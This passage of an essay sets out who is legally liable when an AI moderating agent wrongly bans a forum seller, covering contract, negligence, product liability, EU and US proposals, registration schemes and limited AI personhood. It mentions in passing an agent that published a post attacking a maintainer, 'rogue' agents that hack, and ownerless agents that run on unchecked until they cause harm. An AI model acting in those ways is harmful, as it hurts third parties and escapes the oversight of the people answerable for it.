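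Reviewers also need protection from taking all the blame. An employee who approved 200 expulsions without opening a single account should have to explain why. But if the company gave that employee 1,000 cases to clear in a day, less than 30 seconds each, the manager who set the workload should have to explain it too.

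## Who is liable for what a governing agent does

*Liability* is legal responsibility for harm, which usually means paying compensation. The person blamed for a wrong decision is often not the one who is liable for it. In a community of agents, a member can be harmed when a governed agent cheats it or when a governing agent punishes it for something it didn't do. Rules about who is responsible for cheating often don't cover wrongful punishment.

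Before Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, the site's terms of service had five short rules. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that agents were described as responsible for what they posted, and owners were expected to monitor and manage them. The new terms, which Business Insider reported on 16 March according to DigitalToday, give agents no "legal eligibility" and make users "solely responsible" for what their agents do or fail to do. According to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, this applies whether the agents act "autonomously or otherwise".

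The old rule had little legal force because no court could make an agent pay damages, while the new one names someone who can pay. But both versions concern members' agents, and none of the clauses quoted in press reports covers errors by the site's own moderating agent. If the moderator wrongly banned a member's agent, the owner would probably have to rely on the general law.

The clause also binds only people who accepted it. Outsiders, such as the photographer whose picture was stolen, can still sue anyone the law allows.

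### A wrongful ban and a lost sale

Suppose a buyer's assistant on the camera forum agrees to pay $4,000 for an owner's collection. Before the payment goes through, the administrator mistakes the owner's forty genuine listings for spam and bans the owner's assistant. The buyer goes elsewhere. The forum later restores the account, but by then the best offer is $3,100, so the owner has lost $900.

To separate the possible defendants, suppose also that the host bought the administrator from a software developer, which built it on another company's language model. The owner could sue in contract, for a broken promise, or in *negligence*, for a failure to take reasonable care. *Product liability* covers harm from a defective product, often without any need to prove carelessness. The table shows how each defendant would probably reply, and what all of them would say about the owner:

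| | Contract | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Host** | The terms allowed the ban and excluded lost profits | It took reasonable care, and the loss was only financial | It provided a service and sold the owner no product |
| **Developer** | It had no contract with the owner | The host chose the settings and should have checked the results | The law does not compensate for a lost sale |
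| **Model provider** | It had no contract with the owner | It supplied a general-purpose model and banned nobody | The same, and the model was only a component |
| **Owner** | The owner accepted the terms | The owner let an assistant post forty listings in an hour | Does not apply |

The contract claim against the host depends on the host's terms of service. If they let the host suspend any account for any reason, as large platforms' terms commonly do, the host may not have breached the contract. EU consumer law can strike out unfair terms, but it would help a private seller more than a professional dealer.

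The host would struggle to argue that the mistake was the agent's and not its own. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a similar German ruling from June 2026, which held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court called them "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and did not accept that users could check the answers for themselves. Both cases concerned false information, so they do not settle who pays for a wrongful ban, although a ban is at least as much a part of the forum's business as a search summary is of Google's.

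In negligence, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. Wrongful bans are an obvious risk of automated moderation, so it would not help the host much to argue that nobody could have predicted this particular ban. A host that had seen an audit in which 61% of removals were wrong, and had changed nothing, would be in a weak position. A host that never ran an audit would leave less evidence against itself, although a court can also consider what it ought to have known.

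Courts in many countries are reluctant to award compensation for negligence that causes only financial loss. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects hosts from many claims over what they remove. The owner may have a stronger claim under EU law. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts, including small ones, to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, and Article 54 lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach. The owner could argue that a moderator with so many false positives does not enforce the terms diligently.

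**The developer and the model provider.** Courts may be willing to consider claims against the company that sold an AI system as well as the one that uses it. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that in *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. The banned owner could try a similar argument against the developer. The model provider is less directly involved, and the host's instructions can greatly change a model's decisions.

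*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes a "Downstream Principle", under which whoever in this chain receives an output is responsible for deciding whether to act on it. The model provider is responsible for accepting and responding to a prompt, the agent's builder for acting on the response, and the agent's owner for the agent as a whole. For the ban, this suggests that the host is responsible, because it owned the administrator and let it act on the model's judgement.

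The principle is not law, and it is less convincing at the end of the chain, where Burgess gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the service. The seller chose to trade on the forum but could not inspect the administrator or refuse its decision.

On these facts, the owner's best claim is probably against the host, under the DSA or the contract, but it may not be worth bringing for $900. Owners would have even less reason to sue over ordinary removals. If each of the 1,264 wrong removals a day in the earlier example cost its owner $5, the losses would total about $2.3 million a year, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $5. Liability would then put pressure on the host only if owners could sue as a group or a regulator acted for them.

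### What new laws would change

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will not cover the lost sale. The directive treats software as a product. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable, even if it is not at fault, for harm to people but not for lost money. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan, which makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. The EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

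The directive might matter if a governing agent's mistake injured someone. Suppose the administrator deleted a warning that a camera battery catches fire, and the battery then burned a buyer who would have read the warning. The buyer could argue that the moderation software was defective. Under the directive, a court can consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it later withdrew the proposal. In Jahangir's podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

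In the United States, the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the user of a rogue agent should pay. Criminal law has another gap because many offences require intent. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human, yet "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Paul Ohm, another law professor, was more optimistic about civil claims. He told senators that the common law is flexible enough to handle new situations, though he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

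Several proposals in Congress would assign liability more clearly:

- **The Hawley–Murphy bill** would make both the operators and the developers of agents liable for hacking, under civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.
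- **The AI LEAD Act**, a 2025 bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. Claimants would have four years from discovering the harm and its cause, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The first two respond to agents that break into systems or harm outsiders. A wrongful ban is different because the administrator made bad use of a power the host had given it. The AI LEAD Act is broader, but it could leave the owner with the wrong defendant. Under the bill, a company that deploys an AI system could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The camera forum's host could then be dismissed from the case even though it set the administrator's powers and ignored the complaints. It would remain exposed to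 liability only if it had misused the system or modified it without authorisation.

Courts may act before Congress does. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The case concerns alleged cyberattacks, but a ruling on what counts as adequate monitoring could influence what courts expect of a host.

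### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming this person protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and suddenly left the pilots in control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

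An employee whom the forum names as the administrator's supervisor could end up in the same position. Suppose the supervisor sees the administrator's summary of each case, not the listings themselves, and needs a manager's permission to reverse a ban. If this supervisor approves the wrongful ban, blaming them mostly protects the people who designed the job. It would be fair to blame the supervisor for carelessness if they could see the listings, had time to read them and could reverse a ban or pause the administrator alone.

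The forum's records would show which version was closer to the truth. If the supervisor reversed two bans in every 1,000 while an audit found hundreds of mistakes, the oversight was nominal. The records would also have to show whether the supervisor could realistically have reversed more.

Employers are usually liable for mistakes their staff make at work, so the supervisor would rarely pay the owner's $900. The supervisor is more likely to lose their job or be blamed publicly. The company might also use the supervisor's approval as evidence that it took reasonable care. A court should give that approval little weight unless the supervisor had a real chance to refuse.

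Owners can also become crumple zones, taking the blame for conduct they didn't fully control. If Moltbook's agents still carried out the site's checklist under the new terms, an owner could be "solely responsible" for conduct that the host had requested. A fair rule would divide responsibility between the owner and the host when both shaped what the agent did, though it wouldn't excuse an owner who tells an agent to run a scam. Burgess warns against looking for a human scapegoat and suggests asking which parties operated their part of the system under negligent policies.

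### Tying every agent to a legal person

Dividing responsibility requires knowing who the parties are. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether its authority was valid. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap" and proposes to close it with the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA).

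On the camera forum, it would work roughly like this:

1. The host registers the administrator in an independent registry, which ties it to the company as a *legal person*, meaning a human being or organisation that can hold legal rights and duties.
2. A machine-readable legal document sets out the administrator's powers. It might allow a one-day suspension but require a person's approval for a permanent ban.
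3. Before the administrator acts, software checks the action against that document and the relevant law, and records the result.
4. If the company withdraws the administrator's authority, the system stops accepting its actions.

The forum could also refuse unregistered assistants. This would help most with misconduct by governed agents. When an OpenClaw agent published a post attacking a maintainer, the maintainer waited more than a week to find out who was responsible. With registration, this could have taken minutes.

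AULA would do less for the banned seller, who already knows that the host runs the administrator. The record might prove that the ban exceeded the administrator's powers. But if the administrator had the power to ban spammers and misjudged the listings, a court would still have to decide whether the host had been careless. Among the architecture's limits, the paper lists remaining common law liability and participants who stay outside the system. It leaves empirical testing as an open question.

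Registration could also let companies shift liability away from themselves. A company might register its agents under a subsidiary with no money, or name a junior employee as the responsible person. A registry would need to check that whoever is named has real control over the agent and can pay for the harm it causes.

The paper plausibly argues that companies may avoid using agents if strict liability makes them pay for all the harm their agents cause and they cannot track, limit or insure the risk. That would be a good reason to introduce registration alongside strict liability, but a weaker reason to delay compensation, because the people harmed by an agent are even less able to manage the risk than its owner.

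### Making the agent itself liable

A registry that names a person responsible for each agent fails if that person dies or disappears while the agent keeps running. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running after its owner dies. Such an agent could be trusted to settle disputes, and it might work well for years before a change in the agent or its surroundings made it harmful.

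The paper proposes giving such agents a limited form of legal personhood. On this view, personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately, so an agent could be sued and penalized without being able to vote. Nobody would have to decide whether the agent was conscious. The paper compares this with maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or shut down its software.

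When an agent does have an owner, the paper borrows from Roman law. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund for business, called a *peculium*, and was liable only up to the fund's value. A "digital peculium" would be money or insurance that an agent must have before it can operate.

The main objection to personhood is that it would obscure human responsibility. The people who choose an agent's powers and profit from its work could tell anyone it harmed to sue the agent instead. Suppose the forum's administrator had a fund of $20,000 and wrongly expelled 170 dealers, each of whom lost $900. Their losses would total $153,000, and the fund would cover about 13% of that. If the host's liability were limited to the fund, the dealers would bear the remaining $133,000.

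The paper argues that the case for personhood is strongest for agents with no identifiable owner, because there is no human responsibility left to obscure. In such cases, it adds, seizing the agent's money is better than getting nothing. The paper also predicts that authorities will pursue an agent's operator if they can find one, and warns that owners may otherwise take the benefits of an agent while third parties bear the risk.

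This reply works for an agent whose owner has died, but the objection still applies to the digital peculium when the agent has an owner. A fund would be safer as a guaranteed minimum, with the owner liable for anything above it. Even personhood limited to ownerless agents could give owners a reason to disappear. If the forum's company could escape the dealers' claims by dissolving itself and leaving the administrator to run on its own income, closing down would be cheaper than paying. The law could discourage this by holding whoever started an agent liable for it until another legal person had formally taken over.
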